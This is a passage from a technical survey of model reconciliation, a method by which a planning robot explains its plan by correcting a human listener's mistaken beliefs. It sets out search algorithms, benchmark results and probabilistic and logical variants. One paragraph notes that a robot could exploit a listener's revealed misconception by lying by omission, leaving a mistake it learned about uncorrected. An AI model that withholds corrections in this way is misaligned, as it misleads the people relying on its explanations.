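3. Compute an optimal plan for it. If π costs no more than that plan, stop and return the edits.
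4. Otherwise add every model that is one further edit away, and go back to step 2.

Since the search tests smaller sets of edits before larger ones, the first complete explanation it finds is a shortest one.

When several models have the same number of edits, the search first tests those whose last edit concerns an action in π or in the listener's current best plan. As long as another plan looks better to the listener than π, she needs to learn something about one of those two plans. In the hospital, the commander's best plan uses the north corridor, so the robot tests the edit about the collapse before the two about the cellar. That edit works, so the robot tests only the unedited model and this one. Without this ordering, it might have tested all three single edits.

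The 2017 paper calls this preference an admissible heuristic, a term for estimates that never exceed the true remaining cost. In the published pseudocode, the preference only breaks ties. This keeps the result minimal but gives the search little guidance, since it must still try every edit on its own before trying any pair.

The approximate search replaces the optimality test in step 3 with the three tests from the Fetch section, which need less computation: the plan works, it costs less than it did in H or the expected plan has failed, and every action contributes something. These tests can accept an incomplete explanation, as the cellar example showed, and can also reject a complete one. Suppose the commander's only mistake is to think that the open north corridor costs 4 when it costs 7. Correcting this makes the courtyard, at 6, her best route. But the courtyard costs the same as before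 and the corridor still works, so the second test fails and the search finds no explanation.

### Searching from the planner's model

The search for an MME runs in the opposite direction, starting from R, as if the robot had told the listener everything, and testing which facts the robot could omit. If U is the set of omitted facts, the explanation D − U is monotonic exactly when the plan stays optimal whichever facts in U are missing from the listener's model. The search looks for the largest such U.

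This allows the planner to discard many sets without testing them. If leaving out a set of facts spoils the plan, leaving out any larger set that contains it is also unacceptable. For the Fetch, leaving out only (c), the fact that tucking lowers the torso, makes the plan look impossible, so the planner can skip every omission that includes (c). Leaving out both (a) and (b) also fails, so the planner can omit only one of them. This leaves two MMEs, {b, c} and {a, c}.

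The published pseudocode applies this rule when it adds a set to the queue but not when it removes one. It may therefore queue the omission of (b) and (c) before testing (c) alone. When it reaches that pair, it finds that the plan is optimal, because {a} is complete. An implementation that doesn't check the rule again at this point could wrongly accept {a} as a monotonic explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues measured the effect of the rule on four problems with ten model differences each. Of the 1,024 possible models, the search expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32. These are all powers of two because the search can accept an omission only after confirming that all of its subsets are harmless, and an omission of seven facts has 2⁷ = 128 subsets. The four counts therefore correspond to omissions of seven, six, five and five facts, and so to MMEs with three, four, five and five edits, which are the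 lengths the paper reports for its four BlocksWorld problems.

The shorter the monotonic explanation, the longer this search takes to find it. This is due to the algorithm and not necessarily to the problem. Because the two uses of "every" combine into one, a planner could instead look for a single counterexample, a set of later facts and the shorter plan it allows, without checking all the subsets one by one.

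### The benchmarks of 2017 and 2021

The 2017 paper compared MCEs and MMEs on 12 problems about stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), operating a rover (Rover) and delivering packages (Logistics). The planner Fast Downward computed the optimal plans. Sreedharan and colleagues reprinted the measurements in the 2021 article. The table gives the number of edits, with the search time in seconds in brackets. "Ordered" means the search used the preference for relevant edits.

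| Problem | MPE | PPE | MME | MCE, blind | MCE, ordered | Approximate MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 (1,101) | 2 (35) | 2 (19) | 2 (20) |
| BlocksWorld 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 (586) | 3 (178) | 3 (127) | 3 (119) |
| BlocksWorld 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 (305) | 2 (35) | 2 (12) | 2 (12) |
| BlocksWorld 4 | 10 | 7 | 5 (309) | 3 (168) | 3 (73) | 3 (73) |
| Rover 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 (2,093) | 2 (111) | 2 (101) | 2 (101) |
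| Rover 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 (2,018) | 2 (109) | 2 (102) | 2 (103) |
| Rover 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 (2,102) | 2 (104) | 2 (105) | 2 (103) |
| Rover 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 (3,801) | 1 (14) | 1 (13) | 1 (13) |
| Logistics 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 (14) | 4 (73) | 4 (74) | 4 (64) |
| Logistics 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 (14) | 4 (74) | 4 (71) | 4 (63) |
| Logistics 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 (9) | 5 (98) | 5 (100) | 3 (36) |
| Logistics 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 (9) | 5 (99) | 5 (95) | 3 (36) |

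Both papers give the rule of thumb that an MCE is shorter than an MME, which is much shorter than the MPE. Their table supports this only for BlocksWorld. In two Logistics problems every difference was necessary, so the MCE and MME were as long as the MPE.

PPEs did better in BlocksWorld than in the other two domains, with four to eight edits out of ten. In the third problem the PPE was shorter than the MME, so it can't have been monotonic.

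The run times depend on whether the search starts from H or R. In Rover, the MCE search, which starts from H, found explanations of one or two edits in under two minutes because they lie close to H. The MME search, which starts from R, took more than half an hour on three of the problems and over an hour on the fourth, whose explanation had only one edit. In Logistics, nearly every difference mattered, so the search from R stopped after a few tests, while the search from H tested most of the combinations.

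The approximation was disappointing. In ten of the twelve problems, it returned as many edits as the MCE and took about as long, though it was modestly faster in the first two Logistics problems. In the other two of the twelve, it took about a third of the time but returned three edits where a complete explanation needs five. One possible reason for the small savings is that the quicker tests replace only the check for optimality, while the published search also computes the listener's best plan when it decides which model to try next.

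A second experiment increased the number of model differences in BlocksWorld, using newly generated mental models. It measured the time to find an exact MCE, again in seconds:

| Model differences | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 5 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 109 | 15 | 110 |
| 7 | 7 | 600 | 23 | 607 |
| 10 | 48 | 6,850 | 264 | 6,804 |

On the second problem, the time rose 376-fold, from 18 seconds to almost two hours, while the number of possible models grew only 128-fold, from 8 to 1,024. Either the individual tests became slower, or the search tested some models more than once, which the published pseudocode allows. The first problem took only 48 seconds with the same number of differences, so the number of differences alone is a poor predictor of how long a robot will need.

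### Hitting sets

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* uses failed candidates to choose the next one, instead of trying the sets of edits in order of size. After each failure, methods of this kind find a group of facts of which every successful explanation must contain at least one. The next candidate is the smallest set that includes a fact from each group found so far. The paper reports that its algorithm outperformed earlier methods on planning problems.

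Sreedharan and colleagues object that the method explains first why a plan works and then why it is optimal, which can make the explanation longer than necessary. Suppose a robot passes through a lobby, a door and a staircase. The listener thinks that the door needs a keycard and that the robot has none. Both beliefs are false, since the door needs no keycard and the robot picks one up in the lobby. Correcting either belief would convince her that the plan works. But she also believes that a keycard is enough to use the lift, which would be quicker. If the robot tells her about the keycard, it also has to tell her that the lift needs a code, whereas telling her about the door takes only one edit. A method that first looks only for an explanation of why the plan works could pick either fact, so it may miss the shorter explanation.

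They also note that the method removes false beliefs from the listener's model only when those beliefs contradict the planner's knowledge. A false belief can make a shorter plan look possible without contradicting anything.

### Handing the search to another planner

In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) call existing methods "woefully inadequate" and note that most work still relies on blind search. They translate the whole model reconciliation problem into Stackelberg and FOND planning, for which solvers already exist.

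The analysis covers only models that differ in their initial states, but any other difference can be expressed as a fact that is true or false in the initial state. In the Fetch example, "moving needs a crouched robot" would be such a fact, and the action would require a crouch only if that fact is true.

Their first translation uses Stackelberg planning, a game with one turn for each of two players. The leader acts first and tries to make it impossible for the follower to reach a goal. For explanations, the game goes as follows:

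1. The leader receives two copies of the listener's initial state and makes up to k edits, each of which changes both copies.
2. The leader carries out π in the first copy.
3. The follower wins if π has failed there, or if it can reach π's goal in the second copy with fewer actions than π.

If the follower can't win, the leader's edits are a complete explanation. The leader's choice of edits corresponds to "there is a set of edits", and the follower's choice of plan corresponds to "for every shorter plan".

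Stackelberg planning also closely matches the search for explanations in theory. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) shows that Stackelberg planning is in general no harder than ordinary planning. When plans have polynomial length, however, it is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as finding explanations. Behnke and Steinmetz take this gap as a sign that translating Stackelberg planning into ordinary planning can make plans exponentially longer.

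The second translation uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes and a solution must work whichever outcomes occur. After the edits and π, the planner takes further steps, each of which may turn out to be any action in the model. The solution succeeds only if no sequence of these actions reaches π's goal. Finding such a solution is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so FOND planning is more powerful than the task requires.

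The paper states as a theorem that the generalised problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and sketches a proof, but later says that membership in the class "still has to be established". The theorem looks right, because membership requires only that a computer can run a plan in polynomial time, which it can even when effects depend on conditions.

Sreedharan and Bercher compared both translations with blind search and the hitting-set method on 100 problems, 25 from each of four domains. The domains included Driverlog (drivers, trucks and packages) and Zenotravel (air travel). Each problem had five random changes to the initial state and a time limit of 30 minutes. The table shows how many problems each method solved and its average time on those it solved.

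| Domain | Stackelberg | FOND | Hitting sets | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 25 (5.2 s) | 10 (278 s) | 25 (2.5 s) | 25 (12.7 s) |
| Driverlog | 25 (13.6 s) | 3 (6.8 s) | 25 (128 s) | 25 (14.0 s) |
| Rover | 25 (12.7 s) | 0 | 15 (24.4 s) | 25 (8.3 s) |
| Zenotravel | 25 (189 s) | 5 (0.2 s) | 5 (130 s) | 25 (25.3 s) |

The Stackelberg translation was clearly better than the FOND translation, which solved only 18 of the 100 problems. Its advantage over blind search is much less clear, since both solved all 100 and each was faster on average in 10 of the 20 groups of five problems. Blind search took 15 seconds per problem on average and the Stackelberg translation took 55, mostly because of Zenotravel, where the largest tasks have more than 12,000 actions and the translation needs a copy of every action for each step the follower may take.

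The hitting-set method was the fastest in BlocksWorld but solved none of the larger Rover and Zenotravel tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the method's explanations were ever longer than the minimum, so the objection about the keycard remains untested.

Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the success of blind search to the shortness of the explanations, which averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 edits. The design of the experiment limited the search even more, because five model differences allow only 32 sets of edits, and so at most 32 models to test. With twenty differences and a shortest explanation of four edits, blind search might have to test 6,196 models. In the smallest BlocksWorld tasks, it took an average of 10.9 seconds to test at most 32 models, or at least a third of a second per model. At that speed, the larger search could run past the 30-minute limit.

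The Stackelberg translation may work better in such cases. Its running times hardly varied within a group of problems, even though the explanations differed in length. In the largest Zenotravel task it always took about 328 seconds, while blind search averaged 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 27. The more predictable method might be the better choice for a robot whose listener has an unknown number of misconceptions, but nobody has yet compared the two on problems with many differences.

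Another option is to give the formula from the complexity proof directly to a solver for logical formulas with two quantifiers. Sreedharan and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and the 2026 paper still lists it as future work. The 2026 paper also mentions methods that start with a simplified problem and refine it whenever a solution fails. For explanations, such a method could choose edits that rule out a few foils, look for a shorter plan that remains, and add that plan to the list of foils. Each round would then choose edits against a fixed list, which is a problem in NP.

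The 2026 comparison covers only complete explanations, but the same game could probably produce monotonic ones. The follower would first make any of the remaining edits, as if the listener had learned more, and would then try to show that π fails or that a shorter plan exists. Its options would be exactly the pairs (E′, π′) from the argument above, but π would have to be run again after its edits.

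## Explaining when the listener's beliefs are uncertain

Every search described so far takes the mental model as given, but a real robot's estimate of it will have gaps. The hospital commander may have tried the cellar door since she last looked at her floor plan, or a colleague may have told her about the rubble.

### Candidate mental models

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, represent uncertainty about the listener's beliefs with a tool that designers use when they are unsure about a planner's own model. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, give the example of a designer who doesn't know whether a gripper has a fault that would let it lift only light balls. She lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball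 and gives it a probability.

A model of this kind, called an annotated model, has some items that are certain and others that are only possible. Each possible item is either present or absent, so k possible items give 2ᵏ complete models. Nguyen and colleagues define the robustness of a plan as the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. One of their plans depends on three uncertain items and succeeds in six of the eight models, so its robustness is 3/4 if the models are equally likely. It falls to 0.55 if the probability of one of these items, a possible precondition, rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

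For explanations, the annotated model describes what the listener may believe. Each complete model is a candidate for her mental model. The probability of a candidate is the product of p(f) for every possible item f that it contains and 1 − p(f) for every possible item that it lacks. The robustness of an explanation is

R(E) = the sum of P(Hᵢ) over all candidates Hᵢ in which E is complete.

A conformant explanation is one with R(E) = 1.

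Suppose the robot is sure the hospital commander believes the north corridor is clear. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to her believing the cellar door is unlocked and 0.5 to her believing the passage behind it is clear. It tells her that the corridor has collapsed.

| Her view of the door | Her view of the passage | Probability | Her best route after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | clear | 0.4 | courtyard |
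| locked | blocked | 0.4 | courtyard |
| unlocked | clear | 0.1 | cellar |
| unlocked | blocked | 0.1 | courtyard |

The robustness of this edit is 0.9. If the robot also mentions the rubble in the passage, the explanation is conformant.

The product formula treats her beliefs as independent, which they may not be. If she has visited the cellar, she probably knows about both the door and the rubble. Such a link can make a calculated robustness of 0.9 inaccurate. Whether an explanation is conformant doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, as long as every combination of beliefs is possible, but it does depend on which items the robot lists as uncertain. If the robot wrongly takes one of her beliefs for granted, an explanation with a calculated robustness of 1 can still fail.

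In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) represent the listener's beliefs as logical formulas with weights, where a higher weight means a more certain belief. A single formula with weight 2 has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. They look for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable in the listener's model, without having to make it certain, while limiting the probability that the explanation conflicts with her beliefs. For example, if the commander is sure she saw a clear passage this morning, she may not accept the news about the rubble.

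### Testing two models instead of all of them

The robot could find a minimally complete explanation (MCE) for each candidate version of the listener's beliefs and give the listener all of them. But the combined explanation can fail. Suppose the Fetch robot's operator doesn't know (a) that moving requires a tucked arm or (b) that moving requires a crouch, and the robot is unsure whether she knows (c) that tucking also makes it crouch. If she doesn't know (c), the MCE is {a}. If she does, {a} and {b} are both MCEs, and the planner might pick {b}. The robot would then tell her both (a) and (b), which makes its plan look impossible if she doesn't know (c). Telling her only (a) would work in either case.

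The search for a conformant explanation therefore treats the candidates together, but it tests only two of them:

- The most permissive model contains every possible initial fact and every possible helpful effect. It leaves out every possible precondition, deletion and extra goal.
- The most restrictive model does the opposite.

An explanation passes if, after its edits, the plan is executable and reaches the goal in the most restrictive model, and is optimal in the most permissive one.

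Any plan that works in some candidate also works in the most permissive model. If the robot's plan is optimal in that model, no candidate has a better plan. If it also works in the most restrictive model, it works in every candidate and is therefore optimal in all of them. In the hospital example, the most permissive model has an unlocked door and a clear passage. The cellar is still the better route in that model after the edit about the corridor, so the robot has to mention the rubble.

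The argument requires each action to have the same cost in every candidate. An annotated model lists possible preconditions, effects, initial facts and goals, but only one cost per action. The test therefore doesn't cover a listener whose view of the costs is uncertain.

Sreedharan and colleagues state in the 2021 article that passing both tests is sufficient. If every combination of the uncertain items is possible, passing both is also necessary, because the two extreme models are then candidates. Otherwise an extreme model may describe beliefs that nobody holds, such as the belief that a block is both in the robot's hand and on the table. The robot might then include an edit that no real listener needs.

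The search works like the one for an MCE, except that it applies each edit to both extreme models. It considers any item on which at least one of them differs from the robot's model. With 16 candidates, it took 292 seconds, while finding a separate MCE for each candidate took 936 seconds. With two candidates, both methods took about 11 seconds. The search still slows down as the number of candidates grows, since each uncertain item is also a possible edit.

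With the shortcut, the robot can check whether the robustness is exactly 1, but not whether it is 0.9 or 0.4. To find the exact value, it may have to test the plan in many candidates, so a designer who accepts 90% robustness may save the listener an edit but give the robot more work.

### One message for sixteen models

In the search-and-rescue example that Sreedharan and colleagues use, a robot at point P1 has to collect data at P5. It is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs: whether the path from P1 to P9 is usable, whether the path from P4 to P5 is usable, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs its hands to clear rubble. That makes 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The conformant explanation has three edits:

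- The robot can't use its hands.
- Clearing a passage requires usable hands.
- The path from P1 to P9 isn't clear.

The commander already knew that clearing a passage requires hands, so she didn't need that edit. The robot included it because she might not have known. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that repeating what people already know can annoy them and reduce their trust. They also say that conformant explanations are MCEs, but this is true only for the set of candidates as a whole. A shorter explanation would have been complete for the commander's actual beliefs.

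The published example contains an error. It says the commander wrongly believes the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, which would make the third edit false. The message makes sense if the path is blocked and she may think it is clear.

### Asking before explaining

The robot can avoid repetition by asking the commander what she believes. A conditional explanation is a strategy that specifies whether to ask a question or give an edit for each state of the robot's knowledge about her. Each answer rules out the candidates that don't fit it.

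In the example, the robot asks whether the listener knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, the plan is already optimal in every remaining candidate and needs no explanation. If she doesn't, the robot gives the conformant explanation.

To find such strategies, Sreedharan and colleagues use AO*, a search algorithm for problems in which a solution must cover several outcomes, here the listener's possible answers. The standard version adds the costs of both branches, although she can give only one answer. If each question or edit costs 1, asking first costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, while giving the three edits at once costs 3, so the robot would never ask. They therefore multiply the cost of the higher-cost branch by a factor γ. With γ = 0.4, the value used in the experiments, asking costs 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, which is less than 3, so the robot asks.

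This formula leaves out the probability of each answer, even though the annotated model contains it. If p is the probability that she already knows about the path, the expected length of the exchange is 1 + 3(1 − p). Asking first is shorter on average if p is greater than 1/3.

A question can also give away the answer. If the listener is asked "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?", she learns that it has, but the algorithm assumes that her beliefs stay the same when she answers no. This could do harm in the Fetch example, where an operator who knows only (a) understands the plan until the robot asks whether she knew that moving requires a crouch. A neutral question, such as what she thinks the robot needs before it moves, avoids this.

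Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that asking listeners what they believe can also expose a robot to accusations of lying by omission. If the hospital commander says she thinks the cellar door is locked, the robot can explain only that the corridor has collapsed, without correcting the mistake her answer revealed.

The third strategy, an anytime explanation, is meant to be fast. The robot searches along one line of edits and makes assumptions about the uncertain items as it goes. When the plan passes the test with the two extreme models, the robot asks the listener whether the assumptions were right. If they were, it can give the explanation; otherwise, it uses her answers to rule out other possibilities and continues searching. Given more time, it can look for a shorter explanation.

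The three strategies compare as follows on the four requirements:

| Strategy | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | in every candidate | shortest single message, but may repeat what she knows | not guaranteed | slow |
| Conditional | after her answers | often fewer edits, plus questions | not guaranteed | usually slowest |
| Anytime | after she confirms the assumptions | no guarantee | not guaranteed | usually fastest |

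### Edits, questions and running times

Asking the listener questions can shorten an explanation but lengthen the exchange. In the hospital example, the conformant explanation has two edits. If the robot first asks the commander about the door, there is an 80% chance that she thinks it is locked and needs only one edit. Otherwise she needs two. The explanation then averages 1.2 edits, but the question brings the average exchange to 2.2 items, compared with two if the robot doesn't ask.

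Sreedharan and colleagues compared the strategies on ten problems from each of three planning domains. They created the listener's actual model by removing five random parts from the robot's model. They then marked three of the listener's remaining beliefs as uncertain, which gave eight equally likely candidate models. The table shows six of the 30 problems. The anytime figures are for the first explanation found.

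| Problem | Conformant: edits | Conditional: questions + edits | Anytime: questions + edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld 1 | 6 (135 s) | 3 + 5 (141 s) | 3 + 2 (24 s) |
| BlocksWorld 4 | 2 (11 s) | 1 + 2 (129 s) | 0 + 9 (22 s) |
| BlocksWorld 7 | 5 (343 s) | 3 + 1 (495 s) | 3 + 3 (27 s) |
| Logistics 9 | 6 (1,719 s) | 3 + 4 (1,535 s) | 3 + 1 (22 s) |
| Rover 5 | 2 (15 s) | 0 + 1 (11 s) | 3 + 2 (26 s) |
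| Rover 6 | 2 (146 s) | 1 + 1 (835 s) | 1 + 4 (14 s) |

Conditional explanations had fewer edits than conformant ones in 17 of the 30 problems and never had more. But when the questions are counted too, the exchange was longer in 19 problems and shorter in only four.

Some of the reported differences may come from the implementation or the counting. In the first BlocksWorld problem, both the conditional and the anytime strategy asked three questions, which settled everything the robot was unsure about, yet the anytime strategy then gave two edits and the conditional one gave five. In the fifth Rover problem, the conditional strategy gave one edit without asking anything. An explanation that needs no answers is conformant, so the conformant search should have found this one, but it returned two edits.

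Of the 112 edits in the conformant explanations, 51 told the listener something she already knew. The experiment's setup made this more likely, because she held every belief that the robot was unsure about. A listener who lacked some of those beliefs would have found more of the edits useful.

The anytime search always finished within 30 seconds, while the other two each took almost half an hour on the hardest problem. Its exchanges were longer than the conditional ones in 11 cases and shorter in 13, so the faster method didn't generally make the exchange longer on these problems.

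### Starting beliefs and later discoveries

A conformant explanation holds for many possible starting beliefs, while a monotonic explanation continues to hold after many possible later discoveries. An explanation can have either property without the other.

The Fetch explanation {a} is conformant if the robot is unsure only whether the operator knows (c). It isn't monotonic, because learning (b) can still invalidate it.

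For the reverse case, suppose the hospital robot assumes the commander knows about the rubble in the cellar. For a commander who knows this, "the corridor has collapsed" is monotonic, because the rubble blocks the cellar route whatever she learns about the door. But if the real commander thinks the door is unlocked and the passage is clear, the explanation fails immediately.

Monotonicity and conformance are still closely related. On each uncertain item, the listener either agrees or disagrees with the robot's model, and the least informed candidate disagrees on all of them. Every other candidate has the beliefs that this one would have after learning some facts. An explanation that is monotonic for the least informed candidate is therefore also conformant.

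This argument follows from the definitions and doesn't come from the literature discussed here. It also gives a quick test for monotonicity when the two models agree on action costs. The robot marks all remaining model differences as uncertain and tests the plan in the two extreme models. After {a}, in the most permissive model, tucking makes the Fetch crouch and moving doesn't require a crouch, and the plan is optimal. In the most restrictive model, moving requires a crouch and tucking doesn't provide one, so the plan fails. One optimality check and one simulated run are enough to show that {a} isn't monotonic, however many differences remain.

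### Several listeners

A robot that explains its plan to a team can use the same method even if it knows exactly what each person believes. Sreedharan and colleagues combine the listeners' mental models into one annotated model. They mark an item as certain if all the listeners believe it and as possible if only some do. A conformant explanation for this model works for everyone.

In their example, the robot has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building before it goes to P5. The teammate and the outside commander both wrongly think that the path from P1 to P9 is clear and that the path from P2 to P3 is closed. The teammate also wrongly thinks that nobody can get from P4 to P5. He expects to hand over the tools at P9 and the commander expects the handover at P10, but the robot plans to meet him at P4. One message corrects all three mistakes, although only the teammate needs to hear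 about the path from P4 to P5.

The combined model can contain a set of beliefs that no actual listener holds. Suppose one hospital commander thinks the cellar door is unlocked and knows about the rubble behind it, while another thinks the door is locked and the passage is clear. Both would accept the courtyard route after hearing about the collapsed corridor. But the most permissive model combines the unlocked door with the clear passage, so the robot also has to mention the rubble. This extra edit may still be useful, because if the first commander tells the second only that the door is unlocked, the second will believe both that the door is unlocked and that the passage is clear.

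The robot could instead tailor its explanation to each listener. This avoids telling people what they already know, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that teams rely on shared mental models and that separate explanations may cause confusion. This can happen even when the explanations are true and don't contradict each other. For example, if the Fetch tells one operator (a) and another (b), the first may overhear (b) and no longer understand the plan.

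### Starting without an estimate

A robot that knows nothing about its listener could mark every item as uncertain, but Sreedharan and colleagues doubt in their book that this would produce concise explanations. They suggest learning instead from other people, who hear various facts about the robot's model and say whether each step of a plan makes sense to them. A program learns to predict their answers, and the planner looks for the lowest-cost set of facts after which every step should make sense.

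This works only if the new listener resembles the people who supplied the answers. It also replaces the test for completeness with a prediction about individual steps. The commander might find every step across the courtyard sensible and still think the cellar would have been a better route.

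## The four requirements for logical models, classifiers and language models

Logic is a more general way than planning models to represent what a machine and its listener believe. In logic, model reconciliation can explain any conclusion that follows from the machine's beliefs, such as a schedule or the outcome of an argument.

### Explaining a conclusion in logic

A knowledge base is a set of formulas, and a possible world settles which basic statements are true. A knowledge base entails a conclusion φ, written K ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every possible world where all the formulas are true. The robot's knowledge base K_R entails φ and the listener's, K_H, doesn't. An explanation has two parts. E⁺ contains formulas from K_R that she adds, and E⁻ contains formulas from K_H that she gives up, so that

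(K_H ∪ E⁺) − E⁻ ⊨ φ.

This condition takes the place of completeness. Her remaining beliefs must also be consistent, that is, all true together in at least one possible world. Contradictory formulas entail everything, so without this requirement the robot could "explain" any conclusion by contradicting her. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) builds consistency into its definition of entailment.

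Suppose the cellar door really is locked this time, and the hospital robot knows five facts:

1. It will cross the courtyard or use the cellar.
2. It can use the cellar only if the door is unlocked.
3. The door is locked.
4. It can use the cellar only if the passage is clear.
5. The passage isn't clear.

It follows that the robot will cross the courtyard. The commander knows the door is locked but still expects the robot to use the cellar. This is a hospital version of an example that Vasileiou and colleagues give in symbols.

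### The hitting-set method step by step

The method in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* first sets aside any of the listener's beliefs that contradict the robot's knowledge, in this case her belief about the cellar. It then looks for the fewest facts to add.

Each failed candidate yields a correction set, a minimal set of the robot's facts without which the conclusion could be false. The next candidate is a hitting set, a smallest set that contains a fact from every correction set found so far.

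| Facts added | Does she conclude that the robot will cross the courtyard? | New correction set |
|---|---|---|
| none | no, she doesn't know that these are the only two routes | {1} |
| 1 | no, the robot could use the cellar | {2, 4} |
| 1 and 4 | no, the passage might be clear | {2, 5} |
| 1 and 2 | yes, because she knows the door is locked | |

The commander lacks four facts, so there are 16 possible explanations, and the method tested four of them. The two-fact result is as short as possible because no single fact belongs to both {1} and {2, 4}. The method returns only these two facts to add, although the commander also has to give up the belief that the method set aside at the start.

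The 2021 paper compared the hitting-set method with the search of Chakraborti and colleagues on 12 planning problems. When the listener's model lacked several preconditions and effects of every action, the older search failed to finish any problem within 25 minutes, while the hitting-set method took between 0.2 and 137 seconds. But on one BlocksWorld problem with fewer omissions, the hitting-set method was slower, taking 125 seconds compared with 9.5 for the older search.

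The paper also reports tests on general logic problems, where even the shortest explanation was sometimes very long. One had 708 formulas and took 92 seconds to find. It is as concise as the definition allows, but too long for a person to take in.

### When later facts can undo an entailment

In classical logic, adding a formula never undoes an entailment. A new formula can only rule out some of the possible worlds where the premises hold, and the conclusion is already true in all of those worlds. Later facts therefore cannot invalidate an explanation as long as the listener only adds beliefs.

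An explanation may fail when the commander has to give up one of her beliefs. Suppose the robot wants to explain why the cellar route is closed. Rubble has closed it, and the door is unlocked, but the commander believes the door is locked. The robot could tell her that a locked door closes the route. This is true in general, and combined with her mistaken belief it leads her to the right conclusion. But if she later learns that the door is unlocked, she loses her only reason for that conclusion. The robot could instead tell her that there is rubble in the passage and that rubble closes the route. This explanation takes two facts instead of one, but learning another true fact wouldn't make her give up either of them.

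In general, an explanation is monotonic if its additions, together with the beliefs that the person receiving it shares with the robot, entail the conclusion. The conclusion then follows whichever of her other beliefs she gives up, provided she settles any contradiction in the robot's favour. The 2021 paper imposes this condition on explanations of plans but doesn't present it as monotonicity.

Plans are harder to explain monotonically because an optimal plan involves two different kinds of logical claim. The 2022 article distinguishes entailments, which hold in every acceptable set of beliefs, from conclusions that hold in at least one. "No shorter plan exists" is an entailment, whereas "this plan works" requires only one possible world in which the robot carries out the plan and reaches the goal.

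A new constraint can rule out every possible world in which the plan works. This happens when the Fetch's operator learns that moving requires a crouch but not that tucking provides one. The explanation then fails, even though she has only added a belief.

Adding formulas to a logical planning model never overturns the claim that no shorter plan exists, but correcting the model often requires retracting some. Planning assumes that facts stay as they are unless an action changes them, and a logical encoding has to state this explicitly. In the encoding that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, one type of formula lists the actions that could have made a fact true. If the listener learns that another action has the same effect, she must replace this formula with a weaker one, and a shorter plan may become possible. Similarly, the commander has to give up "the cellar door is locked" before she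 can accept that it is unlocked. In logical terms, the obstacles described earlier add constraints and the opportunities remove them.

The 2022 article also applies the approach to hybrid planning, where optimal planning is undecidable in general. It encodes the task only up to a fixed number of steps, usually the length of the plan. This makes the search for an explanation manageable, but the result doesn't cover plans with more steps, even if some of them would take less time.

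### Counting what the listener has to give up

The 2022 complexity paper objected that the hitting-set method can miss necessary retractions and can return explanations that are longer than necessary, as in the keycard example. In the 2025 journal version of their work on probabilistic explanations, Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method minimised only the additions. Their revised algorithm also returns the retractions, such as the commander's belief about the cellar, but it still chooses the additions before working out the retractions.

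This can produce more edits in total. Suppose the fact "the east wing is closed" explains the robot's route but contradicts the commander's beliefs that three rooms there are open. Two other facts, that the robot's battery is low and that it avoids the east wing when its battery is low, explain the route equally well and contradict nothing. The algorithm would choose the single fact, which requires one addition and three retractions. Sreedharan and colleagues count additions and retractions together, so by their measure the battery explanation is shorter, with two edits instead of four.

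The revised algorithm also still overlooks false beliefs that don't contradict the robot's knowledge.

### Explanations that only make a conclusion more likely

In the 2025 article, the weights that express how sure the listener is of each formula also determine the probability of a possible world, which is proportional to

exp(the sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in it).

The explanatory gain measures how much more probable an explanation makes the conclusion:

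G(E, φ) = log₂( P(φ | E) / P(φ) ).

This example from the article uses statements about the hospital in place of the original symbols. The formula "there was an aftershock" has weight 1, and "an aftershock blocks the corridor" has weight 2. The probability that the corridor is blocked is then 0.73.

| Explanation | Probability that the corridor is blocked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| there was an aftershock | 0.88 | 0.27 |
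| an aftershock blocks the corridor | about 0.79 | 0.11 |
| both | 1 | 0.45 |

Completeness has become a matter of degree. In the article's main example, a supervisor asks why an office robot avoided a corridor. The explanation raises the probability that her model assigns to the robot's conclusion from 0.4 to 0.7. An increase to 0.41 would also qualify as an explanation.

Weakening completeness also weakens monotonicity. If an explanation entails the conclusion, the conclusion's probability is 1 and stays at 1 whatever else turns out to be true. But if the explanation raises the probability only to 0.88, a later fact can lower it. For example, a listener who has heard only about the aftershock might learn that it didn't block the corridor.

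All explanations that entail the conclusion have the same gain, so the article adds a second measure, explanatory power:

EP(E, φ) = G(E, φ) + γ · P(E),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The second term favours explanations that are themselves likely to be true. In one example, two explanations both entail the conclusion and have probabilities of 0.68 and 0.80. With γ = 0.5, their powers are 0.59 and 0.65, so the second is better.

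For model reconciliation, the gain has another term, which measures how much giving up E⁻ raises the probability of E⁺:

G = log₂( P(φ | E⁺) / P(φ) ) + log₂( P(E⁺ | not E⁻) / P(E⁺) ).

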